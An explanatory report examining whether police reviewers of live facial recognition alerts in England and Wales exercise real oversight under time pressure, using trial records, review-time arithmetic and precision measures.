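# Human review of real-time AI alerts: whether a check under time pressure is real oversight

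## What is a human reviewer of AI alerts meant to do?

An AI alert is a message that an AI system may have found something it looks for and that a person should decide what to do. Police forces and security firms receive alerts when a camera detects a face resembling a wanted person's, microphones pick up a sound like a gunshot, or video software classifies an object in someone's hand as a weapon. The reviewer accepts or rejects the alert before anyone acts on it, a step British police call adjudication. This arrangement is more generally called a human in the loop, meaning that the system may not act until a person has decided. People also often propose it for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions themselves, such as running commands or sending messages.

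Reviewers of live alerts have limited time to decide. Review latency is the time from the alert to the reviewer's decision, and the review window is the time before it is too late to act or to prevent the action. A short window for a single alert creates deadline pressure. Many alerts for one reviewer create load pressure, even if each could wait a little. Every system has a timeout default, which is what happens if the reviewer does not decide in time. When a system flags a face in a crowd, the default is harmless to the passer-by, who walks on. Other systems may act unless someone stops them.

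### From camera to street

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images the system looks for. (Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image with a database after the event.) The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for police forces in England and Wales, divides the technical work into six stages. Staff first compile the watchlist, and the software turns each face on it into a set of numbers. A camera then films people as they cross a marked-out space called the zone of recognition. The software finds the faces in the footage, turns each into numbers in the same way, compares them with the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes the threshold, the system raises an alert.

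Someone has to choose that threshold, and the choice affects how many alerts reach the reviewer. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 actors, extras and police cadets walking through real London deployments. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 images on the watchlist, the software recognised people on the list 89% of the times they walked past, and raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not on it. With 1,800 images, recognition stayed at 89% and false alerts fell to about one in 57,000. Lowering the threshold to 50 with the larger watchlist produced statistically significant differences between demographic groups, and the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people.

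Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), an alert shows a trained operator or an engagement officer the camera image and the watchlist image side by side. The operator monitors the screen, assesses the alert and logs it. The engagement officer, who may then approach the person, makes the final decision. Both have to allow for things that can cause the software to make errors, such as a lowered head, poor light or glare.

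Some alerts go through more than one reviewer. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at UK ports, a police officer reviews the image first and passes a match to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If the second reviewer agrees, a description goes to another immigration officer, who approaches the passenger and establishes their identity, nationality and legal status. An alert must not automatically lead to an approach.

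In The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), a reporter watched a deployment in Victoria, central London. Within an hour, the system alerted an officer in the control van. Officers nearby approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later explained that the alert concerned court restrictions on him, not an arrest warrant. We therefore can't tell from his release whether the match was wrong, which is a recurring difficulty in judging alerts by what happens afterwards.

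The conversation in the street is a second check. The officer can ask for a name and look at documents, which the reviewer of two images could not do. British Transport Police officers may not treat an alert alone as grounds for arrest, search or detention, and should normally make further checks first. But this second check happens after the police have stopped the person, so the review of the images is the last chance to catch a mistake before it affects an innocent passer-by.

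### Why put a person there?

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) give practical, ethical and legal reasons for having people oversee AI. People can catch inaccurate or discriminatory outputs and take over when a system fails. They also bring human judgment to decisions that affect other people's lives, and can be held accountable for those decisions. Some laws also require human oversight, as the European AI Act does for high-risk uses.

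The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a longer list of roles for the reviewer. These include correcting errors and bias, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, bearing accountability and adding friction, which means slowing a process down. The list also includes "stand-in" and "warm body" roles, where much of the purpose is to have a human present. An organisation that never says which of these roles it wants the reviewer to fill can hardly find out whether the reviewer is filling it.

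Officers who review police alerts are most often meant to improve accuracy and fairness, but neither improvement is guaranteed. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm but not human review, so its results cannot show whether officers reduce or increase the differences between demographic groups.

The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction or announcement, as a reviewer does when accepting a false alert.

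*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the bias weak when users follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer who never really looks at the second photograph shows the weak form, while one who notices that the ears are different and still sends an officer shows the strong form. More time might help the first reviewer, but it is less clear how it would help the second.

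In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that the bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to focus on other things. The bias is therefore not simply laziness. A long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Four measures are enough to describe what a reviewer adds. The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people scanned. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The catch rate is the share of false alerts the reviewer rejects, and the loss rate is the share of correct alerts the reviewer rejects.

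In an invented deployment, a camera scans 100,000 people, 30 of whom are on the watchlist. The system raises correct alerts for 25 of the 30 and false alerts for 100 other people. Its false alert rate is 0.1%, the maximum that the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends for most deployments. Yet four in five of its alerts are wrong. The table shows how three imaginary reviewers handle those 125 alerts.

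| | Accepts every alert | Compares the faces | Rejects four in five at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert rate of the system | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision before review | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False alerts rejected, of 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct alerts rejected, of 25 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss rate | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Precision after review | 20% | 50% | 20% |

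The false alert rate can be 0.1% while four in five alerts are wrong because almost everyone who walks past is not wanted, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. If 300 listed people had passed and the software had recognised them equally well, there would have been 250 correct alerts and roughly 100 false ones, a precision of 71%. If no listed person had passed, every alert would have been wrong. The false alert rate would have been about 0.1% in both cases.

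When the Metropolitan Police began regular use of facial recognition in 2020, the news site DIGIT reported the force's claim of one false alert per 1,000 faces alongside an independent review that put the inaccuracy at 81%. The force counted false alerts as a share of faces scanned, while the review counted them as a share of all alerts. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also counted per alert, and found that 150 of the first 175 matches since 2016 were false. Both measures are legitimate, and the person scanned may care more about the first, but the second shows how often the alerts a reviewer sees are wrong.

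Precision after review follows from the other measures. Write *p* for precision before review, *C* for the catch rate and *L* for the loss rate. Out of any batch of alerts, a share *p* is correct and the reviewer keeps 1 − *L* of those. A share 1 − *p* is false and the reviewer lets through 1 − *C* of those. Dividing the correct alerts that remain by all the alerts that remain gives

$$\text{precision after review} = \frac{p(1-L)}{p(1-L) + (1-p)(1-C)}$$

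For the reviewer who compares the faces, this is 0.2 × 0.8 divided by (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 50%. The formula is simpler as odds. Review multiplies the ratio of correct to false alerts by (1 − *L*)/(1 − *C*). Here the ratio was 1 to 4 and the multiplier is 4, so the ratio after review is 1 to 1. When *C* and *L* are equal, the multiplier is 1 and precision does not change, which is why the random rejecter in the last column only reduces the number of stops, correct and mistaken alike.

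That reviewer has the same catch rate as the careful one, so the catch rate alone cannot measure good review. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing people who work with AI, makes the general point that a test scoring only caught errors "rewards suspicion". It borrows its remedy from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. In the terms used here, a reviewer's sensitivity is

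$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(C) - \Phi^{-1}(L)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful reviewer scores about 1.7 and the random one scores zero. Sensitivity is separate from caution. If the careful reviewer becomes more suspicious without becoming any better at comparing faces, and pushes the catch rate up to 90%, the loss rate rises to about 34%. Precision after review improves to 62%, at the cost of more wanted people walking away.

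Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the alerts coming in, and the invented deployment does not closely resemble London today. South West Londoner found from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's own false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. If 0.56% of alerts were wrong before review, the careful reviewer from the table, given 1,000 alerts, would stop four or five false ones and reject about 199 correct ones. A check that is clearly worth having on an inaccurate system can therefore do more harm than good on an accurate one, unless it rejects very few correct alerts.

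Official records make it hard to find out how often reviewers reject correct alerts. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines a "false alert" as one that the operator judges to be a mismatch without anyone approaching the person. A "confirmed false alert" requires an approach. So if a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct alert, the wanted person walks on and the alert is recorded as false. Records could also count a wrong match as correct. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people trigger alerts without officers stopping them, and some of those matches were recorded as true. Forces could measure how often reviewers reject correct matches by putting known staff on a test watchlist and sending them past the camera. They already do this to measure how often the software recognises people.

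### Conditions and outcomes

Real oversight needs certain conditions to be in place before the first alert arrives. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, the skill and time to assess it, and the authority to refuse, and a refusal has to take effect.

This list is close to that of Sterz and colleagues, who ask when a person can reduce a risk. They say the person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), and intentions that fit the role. The person also needs self-control, which an exhausted reviewer may lack. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break the requirements down differently. Their overseer must have the right information, detect what matters in it, interpret it correctly, and then have a workable way to intervene at that moment.

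A reviewer needs skill as well as evidence, because someone shown two photographs may still be bad at comparing strangers' faces. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes people to the system's mistakes, since someone who has only seen correct matches has little idea what a wrong one looks like.

A reviewer can lack the authority in practice to reject an alert, even when the rules grant it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the system should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". An officer whose supervisor counts stops per shift is allowed to reject an alert but has a reason not to. Sterz and colleagues call refusals that change nothing pseudo-options, and give the example of a stop button that does not work. Rejecting an alert is also a pseudo-option if the rejection reaches the street after a colleague has already detained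 the person flagged.

Time pressure affects several of these conditions. A reviewer with only a few seconds may not learn enough to judge, and a fraction of a second may be too short even to press the button. Sterz and colleagues still count some fast decisions as genuine, such as when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and slams the stop button. But that danger is obvious at a glance, and it is harder to tell whether two similar faces belong to the same person when one is half turned from the camera.

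An auditor can check most of these conditions from a policy document, a training record and a look at the screen. The outcome test is whether the reviewer rejects wrong alerts and keeps right ones. In the terms above, the catch rate must be well above the loss rate, and the loss rate must be low enough for the alerts coming in. A reviewer may meet every formal condition and still accept every alert. Failing a condition is therefore stronger evidence of a bad result than meeting them all is of a good one. Gaube and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of oversight, judging its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

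This test may be too narrow, since a reviewer could matter for dignity or accountability without ever changing a result. A person who has been stopped may well want a human being to answer for it. But according to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge and control over their own actions. A reviewer who lacks the power and the knowledge cannot fairly be blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn about this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it.

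## How long does a reviewer have?

Time is one of the things a reviewer may lack. When a camera picks out a face in a crowd, the person keeps walking, and officers can reach them only for so long. The review can take up only part of that time, because the software has to recognise the face first, and afterwards someone has to tell the officers in the street, who have to find the right person.

### Where the seconds go

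The College of Policing defines recognition time as the average time between a person on the watchlist passing a camera and the system raising an alert. It says forces should keep this time short enough to respond effectively before the person has moved too far away. It doesn't specify a number of seconds, but in an evaluation for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, the National Physical Laboratory (2023) expected a recognition decision within seconds of filming.

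South Wales Police had trouble with delayed alerts in their first deployments, around the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff. One researcher on Cardiff University's evaluation saw a lag of 90 seconds between the system detecting a match and the operator receiving the alert, long enough for a person walking at an ordinary pace to cover about 125 metres. An operator said this lag made the tool "operationally useless". A second researcher described a recurring lag of one or two seconds.

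The hardware appeared to be overloaded. Police had set the software to analyse up to ten faces in each of 30 frames a second, or 300 faces a second. They halved the limit on the second day and had cut it to 50 by the end of the autumn. The supplier, NEC, later recommended 20. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science standards body, says that a system that has to process too many faces may respond late, or skip frames to catch up and miss people.

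Even a fast system can use up time choosing which image to show. It can raise an alert on the first image that passes the threshold, which may not be the clearest one. If it waits for a better image, the reviewer has an easier comparison but less time to make it. Some systems can add a short video clip, which OSAC warns may take longer to review.

Once the reviewer accepts an alert, officers nearby need a description, usually by radio. In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes quote a field note from London's Leicester Square in December 2018, when neither the radio nor the tablets in the police van worked. The reviewing officer leaned out to try the radio again, then set off after the person on foot. The observer called the decision "near instant". Later reflection showed that the person lacked moles visible in the watchlist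 photograph and had eyes of a different colour.

Finding someone can be just as hard. Facial recognition needs a close-up, which may leave out the clothes and surroundings that officers would use to spot the person. In Cardiff, a camera captured a cyclist's face but not the bicycle, and officers could not understand how the suspect had disappeared so quickly.

### A worked example

Suppose a person on the watchlist passes a camera at 1.4 metres a second and a team of officers is waiting 40 metres ahead. The person reaches them in about 29 seconds. The other figures in this table are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

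| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Walk from the camera to the officers | 29 |
| Recognition time | −2 |
| Relay by radio | −8 |
| Finding the person | −10 |
| **Left for review** | **9** |

Nine seconds is probably enough to compare two photographs once, but it leaves little time for a second opinion. If two people had to review the alert in turn, as the Home Office requires at ports, they would have to complete both reviews in those nine seconds.

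The time a reviewer has depends heavily on where the officers stand, since every extra 10 metres from the camera adds about seven seconds. At Stratford in east London in 2018, officers stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, a research group that observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials, found that people walked past these officers within a few seconds of an alert. If the team in the example stood only 10 metres from the camera, the other steps alone would take about 13 seconds longer than the time available, leaving no time to look at the photographs.

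Officers who stand further from the cameras give the reviewer more time, but they also give the person more chances to turn off or disappear into a crowd. Standing close does not always prevent this. Fussey and colleagues describe a Stratford alert that matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The officers were too close to the cameras, and she had already walked into a busy shopping centre. They eventually found her and determined that the match was wrong.

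The deadline is less strict than the subtraction suggests, because officers can follow someone. If they set off ten seconds late, the person is 14 metres ahead. Officers walking at two metres a second would catch up in about 23 seconds if they kept the person in sight.

Pictures on a handset could save time on both the relay and the search. If they halved those two steps in the example, the time for review would double to about 18 seconds. South Wales Police tried to give officers a phone app for this purpose, but it disconnected without warning and sometimes delivered alerts late.

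### Nobody publishes the review times

No British force appears to publish how long its reviewers take, so it is hard to say whether nine seconds is realistic. The College of Policing asks forces to consider recognition time but lists no equivalent measure for review. OSAC's recommended measures of human decisions cover whether the reviewer was right, but not how long the decision took.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* lists the length, threshold, number of alerts and alert outcomes for each deployment, but has no column for how long reviewers took. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* covers a trial in Croydon, south London, where staff monitored fixed cameras remotely. The 35 minutes is the average operating time per arrest and doesn't show how quickly anyone reviewed an alert.

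In the London trials, independent observers from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project recorded the time of each alert but not the time of the decision. Their notes describe some decisions as very fast and others as involving "some deliberation". These descriptions are useful, but they cannot show whether reviewers make more mistakes when they have five seconds than when they have twenty.

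### One urgent alert or many at once

The walking example is about deadline pressure, which a single alert can cause. Load pressure depends on how often alerts arrive. If they arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per second, the chance that at least one more arrives during a review lasting *t* seconds is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

In Ilford, east London, the Metropolitan Police recorded 12 alerts in six hours on 6 January 2026, or two an hour. At this low rate, *rt* for a 30-second review is 2 ÷ 3,600 × 30, or about 0.017, and the chance of a second alert during the review is 1.7%. The number of alerts in Ilford was fairly typical. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 2,077 alerts from 203 London deployments over a year, or about ten per deployment.

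The Champions League deployment had a much higher alert rate, with 2,632 alerts in four days at about eight sites, or about 82 per site per day. Football crowds tend to arrive together, so suppose that half of a site's daily alerts came in one hour. With 41 alerts in that hour, the chance of another arriving during a 30-second review is 29%.

When *rt* is greater than 1, alerts arrive faster than the reviewer can deal with them, and the backlog grows without limit. For that to happen, reviews would have to average more than 88 seconds in the busy hour at Cardiff, or more than half an hour at Ilford's rate.

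Alerts can wait for review even when the reviewer works fast enough to keep the backlog from growing without limit. If every review in the busy hour takes 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about eight seconds. If each takes a minute, the average wait is more than a minute. Even an eight-second wait would use up nearly all the review time in the walking example, so load pressure can become deadline pressure. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, so it understates the wait when they come in clusters, as they did at Romford in 2019.

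A technical fault can also create a queue of alerts. At the Champions League, one screen froze with a dialogue box open, and the operators had to wait while more alerts came in. On a street, the people flagged in waiting alerts eventually walk out of reach.

Police forces can reduce reviewers' workload by generating fewer poor alerts. The threshold in Cardiff was 0.55, and more than 1,600 of the alerts had similarity scores of 0.57 or below, so a slightly higher threshold would have removed most of them. Cardiff University also found that 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. For 13 of them, the police used photographs taken outside the controlled conditions of a custody suite. South Wales Police later raised the threshold and used better photographs.

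Neither these changes nor extra reviewers would give a reviewer longer to decide on any one alert. Extra reviewers also cannot make up for a shortage of officers in the street. At a boxing event in Cardiff later in 2017, two possible matches came in from different locations at almost the same time, and the available teams could not deal with both.

### What happens if nobody decides in time

If an officer doesn't act on a live facial recognition alert in time, normally no one is stopped. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* explains that trained officers assess alerts and "decide what action, if any, is necessary". Delay can therefore make the police miss a suspect, but it does not in itself cause a wrongful stop. A designer could instead let an AI agent proceed when an approval prompt times out, and a mistaken action would then go ahead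 if the reviewer was slow.

Police have lost people after accepting an alert. In Soho in December 2018, reviewers accepted two alerts after some deliberation, and officers then lost both people in the crowd. One of the images also showed no clothing that the reviewers could describe, so time was not the only problem. At Oxford Circus in 2022, the Metropolitan Police counted all four alerts as true, but according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*, only three led officers to engage and arrest someone.

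If the default is not to stop anyone, a slow review does not lead to a stop, but a hasty one may still send officers to an innocent person. Reviewers may lose a suspect by waiting, so the short window gives them a reason to accept the alert first and let officers check identity in the street.

Police practice can also weaken the default. In some London trials, reviewers radioed a description of the person to officers while still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave the reviewers more time to think and helped officers keep the person in sight. But officers tried to stop the person every time this happened, even when the reviewers eventually rejected the match.

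At the second Romford trial, the system sent alerts to officers' handsets and the control room at the same time. Officers with handsets decided to intervene at least five times, mostly while the control room was still deliberating. Three of those five matches were wrong. The reviewers in the van had also adopted a policy of intervening when they disagreed among themselves. As a result, an undecided review no longer reliably prevented a stop.

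The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project suggests making it clearer whether a radio message is an instruction to watch someone or to intervene. If officers only watched the person until the review was over, the reviewer would have more time and the person would not face a stop that nobody had approved.

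## What did reviewers do in the first British trials?

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) is probably the most detailed account of people reviewing live alerts, and one of the oldest. It covers six Metropolitan Police deployments between June 2018 and February 2019, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey, a sociologist, watched all six, mainly from the control room where officers decided what to do about each alert. The force's alerts have since become far more accurate, and BBC News reported only ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025. The trials are therefore poor evidence of how often alerts are wrong today, but they are still useful evidence of how officers behave when many alerts are wrong and the person flagged is walking away.

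### What happened to 42 alerts

The system raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before officers were in place to respond, and one for a person officers had already stopped that afternoon. The table shows what happened to the other 42.

| | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong match | Stopped, right match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
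| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

Officers accepted 26 alerts, lost four of the people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks confirmed eight matches. Precision before review was at least 19% (8 of the 42 alerts), and precision among the people stopped was 36% (8 of 22). The force had told reviewers to decide on the balance of probability, which means accepting a match if it is more likely right than wrong. If their judgements had met that standard, most of the people they stopped should have been the right ones, but nearly two-thirds were not.

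The 81% error rate in news coverage counts the other 34 alerts as wrong, although officers had checked the person's identity in only 14 of them. The force also objected to the report's tone, which its deputy assistant commissioner, Duncan Ball, called "negative and unbalanced", as quoted in Verdict. The force had seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply.

Arrests do not reliably show whether the reviewers were right. The alerts in Soho and Romford led to eight correct matches and eight arrests, but the two groups of people were not identical. In Romford, the software correctly matched someone who was still on an outdated watchlist but no longer wanted. In Soho, it matched someone wrongly, but officers arrested the person after a fingerprint check showed that they were wanted for something else. A reviewer comparing two faces could not have known either fact.

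If every rejected alert was false, then reviewers rejected 16 of the 30 false alerts with a known outcome, a catch rate of 53%. Nobody can confirm that they were all false, because the people in the rejected alerts walked on without an identity check. Fussey and Murray point out that some rejections were easy because the people in the two images plainly differed in age, gender or race, while others were harder.

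The result is quite sensitive to this assumption. If two of the 16 rejected alerts were correct, the catch rate was 50% and the loss rate was 20%. If six were correct, the catch rate was 42% and the loss rate was 43%, so the reviewers did no better than rejecting alerts at random. Six is probably too many, because reviewers noted that the gender did not match in two of the rejected alerts and the ethnicity did not match in a third, and in another the watchlist photograph was of a much older woman. So review probably helped, but reviewers still sent officers to at least 14 people they were not looking for.

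### The presumption to intervene

Reviewers accepted the first seven of these alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third deployment, in Soho on 17 December 2018. From then on they rejected 16 of 35. Experience may have made them more sceptical, but the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed.

Early briefings may have encouraged officers to accept alerts. They heard at every briefing that an alert alone did not establish who someone was, but in June 2018 an officer also told them that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Even if that had been true, it would have been no reason to accept an alert, because a system can spot everyone on its watchlist and still raise most of its alerts for people who are not on it.

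Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that doubtful cases tended to end in a stop. The early radio descriptions and the policy of intervening after a disagreement contributed to this. The handsets also contributed, because officers carrying them often overrode the control room when it rejected an alert but never when it accepted one.

The force intended the handsets as an extra check on matches that the control room had already accepted. In practice, they gave officers in the street another way to start a stop. The handsets did not apply the 0.55 threshold, so they also showed weaker matches that the control room's system would have left out.

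A second reviewer can make a check stricter or looser, depending on whether both reviewers must accept an alert or either one can. For example, two reviewers might each reject 80% of false alerts and 20% of correct ones, with independent mistakes. If 20% of alerts are correct before review, one reviewer alone would raise precision to 50%. If both must accept an alert, as at UK ports, only 4% of false alerts get through and precision rises to 80%, but 36% of correct alerts are lost. If either can accept it, 36% of false alerts get through and precision is only 40%. The real differences would be smaller because two people looking at the same photographs will often make the same mistake, but an extra reviewer who can only add stops still makes the check looser.

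In one of the handset stops at Romford, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform about 20 metres from the police van and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was visibly distressed, and the match was wrong. The control room rejected the alert, but only after the officers had stopped him.

Boredom could also make reviewers more likely to accept an alert. The second Stratford deployment produced one alert in ten hours, and reviewers accepted it even though it was wrong. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after hours of watching a screen, reviewers may welcome a rare alert as a relief and a chance to act. One case cannot establish this, and Fussey and Murray recommend measuring whether reviewers accept more alerts, and make more mistakes, after long quiet periods.

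### Would more time have helped?

Some of the wrong stops seem to have resulted from haste, including the Leicester Square pursuit on 17 December 2018, when the radio and tablets failed. The next day, another officer left the van just as quickly. Colleagues still looking at the picture, which they could not enlarge, were starting to conclude that the age difference ruled out a match. By then the officer had stopped the person, who turned out to be the one on the watchlist. This was the only match officers confirmed that day.

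Fussey and Murray say that this success does not justify acting so early in general, because every other alert that day was either wrong or rejected. Their own log weakens this argument, because nobody checked whether any of the other eight alerts was wrong. Reviewers rejected six of them, and for the other two, officers lost the person in the crowd.

In a similar case at Romford on 14 February 2019, the control room rejected an alert, but officers in the street stopped the person anyway and the match was correct. So in two of the eight correct matches, the slower judgement was wrong or leaning towards the wrong answer.

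In six stops recorded in the log and accompanying notes, a slower judgement conflicted with a faster one. Two were the correct matches just described, and the other four were wrong stops, made after the Leicester Square pursuit and by officers with handsets at Romford (three stops). If the slower judgement had decided all six, officers would have made four fewer wrong stops and two fewer correct ones. Six of the 16 people stopped would then have been correct matches (38%), compared with the actual 8 of 22 (36%).

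That is almost no improvement in precision, though six cases are far too few to be conclusive. The later look at the Leicester Square images also had the benefit of hindsight. Fussey and Murray say that the control room rejected all three of the wrong handset matches, but judging by their log, it seems to have been too busy with the previous alert to deal with one of them.

Fussey and Murray recommend giving reviewers as much time as possible, even if officers then find it harder to reach people, because they put the rights of the people scanned ahead of operational convenience. Their argument could hold even if extra time made reviewers no better at telling faces apart. Slower review would still have spared four people a mistaken stop, although two people on the watchlist would have walked away. But the six cases give little support to the idea that more time alone would have made reviewers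 accurate.

### What a higher threshold would have done

The police could also have set the software to raise fewer doubtful alerts. In all six London deployments, the threshold was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, as the manufacturer recommended. Fussey and Murray list the scores for Soho and Romford, so readers can see which of those 37 alerts a higher threshold would have removed. The table compares the outcomes of all 37 alerts with the outcomes of those that scored at least 0.61.

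| | Threshold of 0.55 | Threshold of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 37 | 7 |
| Stopped, right match | 8 | 6 |
| Stopped, wrong match | 9 | 0 |
| Lost in the crowd | 4 | 0 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 16 | 1 |

With the higher threshold, six of the seven remaining alerts would have been correct, and reviewers rejected the seventh. None of the nine wrong stops would have happened, including the stop of the schoolboy, whose score was 0.56. The police would have missed two correct matches, which also scored 0.56.

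We can compare the higher threshold with the officers, again assuming that every alert the officers rejected was false. The threshold would have removed 24 of the 25 false alerts (a catch rate of 96%) and two of the eight correct ones (a loss rate of 25%). The officers rejected 16 of the 25 false alerts (64%) and no correct ones. Their loss rate is zero because the assumption counts any correct alert they rejected as false. Their figures also include the occasions when colleagues in the street overrode the control room.

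This comparison overstates how well the threshold works, because it is easy to choose a good one after seeing the results. The sample is tiny, and three of the seven remaining alerts scored exactly 0.61. A threshold of 0.62 would have left only four alerts, all correct, and the police would have missed half of the eight correct matches. No scores have been published for Stratford, where all five matches were wrong. No one knows how many people on the watchlist walked past and scored below 0.55.

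A good threshold for one algorithm may be bad for another. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* covers a later National Physical Laboratory test of the force's software. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time and falsely matched 0.017% of others. These figures are encouraging, but they cannot show that 0.61 was the right threshold for the earlier trials.

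Reviewers could see the scores, and Fussey and colleagues found that a high score tipped several London decisions towards a stop. Relying on a high score was reasonable, though it may sound like automation bias. In Soho and Romford, all six people whom officers stopped after an alert scoring at least 0.61 were correct matches, compared with 2 of the 11 they stopped after lower scores. The mistakes came from accepting alerts with low scores. However, if a reviewer simply follows the score, a threshold could do the same job without anyone having to decide in seconds.

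### South Wales reviewers rejected far more

South Wales Police started with the same supplier and threshold, but their reviewers accepted few of the early alerts. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), Cardiff University's study of the trial, found that reviewers accepted only 78 of the 2,632 alerts (3%) around the Champions League final. So reviewers do not always defer to the machine, at least when it is so often and so obviously wrong. The many poor alerts left some of them bored and frustrated, and they lost confidence in the system.

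The force tried a threshold of 0.60 at an Elvis festival that September. The system raised 18 alerts in two days, and reviewers accepted 11. The force thought this was very few alerts and lowered the threshold to 0.57 for its next big event, a boxing match, where reviewers accepted five of 60 alerts. A police force may tolerate more false alerts to avoid missing people, which leaves its reviewers with more sorting to do.

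Davies and colleagues report that the share of alerts that were "true positives" rose from 3% at the Champions League to 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018. They credit a new algorithm and reviewers' growing familiarity with the settings. But they count an alert as a true positive whenever the reviewer judged it correct, so the figure measures how often reviewers accepted alerts, not how often they were right to accept them.

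At the Six Nations, reviewers accepted 22 of 48 alerts. Officers confirmed five of these matches and made arrests, and they stopped seven people who turned out to be wrongly matched. The outcomes of the other ten are unclear or missing. Of the 12 matches with a known outcome, 42% were correct, close to London's 36%. These numbers are uncertain because the evaluation reports five arrests at the Six Nations in one place and two in another.

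The records have larger gaps elsewhere. Reviewers wrote their decisions in logbooks, some carefully and some hardly at all. The outcome is unknown for 654 of the old algorithm's 2,710 alerts (24%) and for a similar share of the new algorithm's.

The police also missed a good chance to measure the loss rate. At the Champions League they had put their own staff on a separate watchlist, so they could have known when a match was correct. The system raised 367 alerts for this list. Reviewers rejected 196 of them and recorded no decision for 157. Staff matches were then logged less well, and Davies and colleagues left these matches out of the results for later events.

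Before the Champions League, an engineer from the supplier trained reviewers for only about three hours to use the software, build a watchlist and recognise an alert on the screen. People who joined later had no formal training, just brief instructions from someone who had used the system before. Police officers and civilian staff sometimes reviewed alerts together, and the group often left the decision to the officers. This suggests that rank or status, as well as the faces on the screen, may have influenced some decisions.

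### Acting on a computer's suspicion

Davies and colleagues proposed calling the technology "assisted" facial recognition instead of "automated", because people made the final decision. When Davies and Innes later combined their material with Fussey's observations in London, they kept the term but gave more attention to how the software shapes that decision. An officer can recognise a wanted person in the street unaided, but with live facial recognition the software first flags a possible match, which the officer then interprets. Fussey and colleagues therefore describe officers as more like intermediaries, whose suspicion starts with a computer.

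The watchlist adds to this effect. Before an alert appears, the police have classed the person in the watchlist photograph as someone of interest, and the reviewer may see what offence they are wanted for. Reviewers in South Wales found this information useful. It can help them judge how urgent it is to find the wanted person, but not whether that person is the one in front of the camera.

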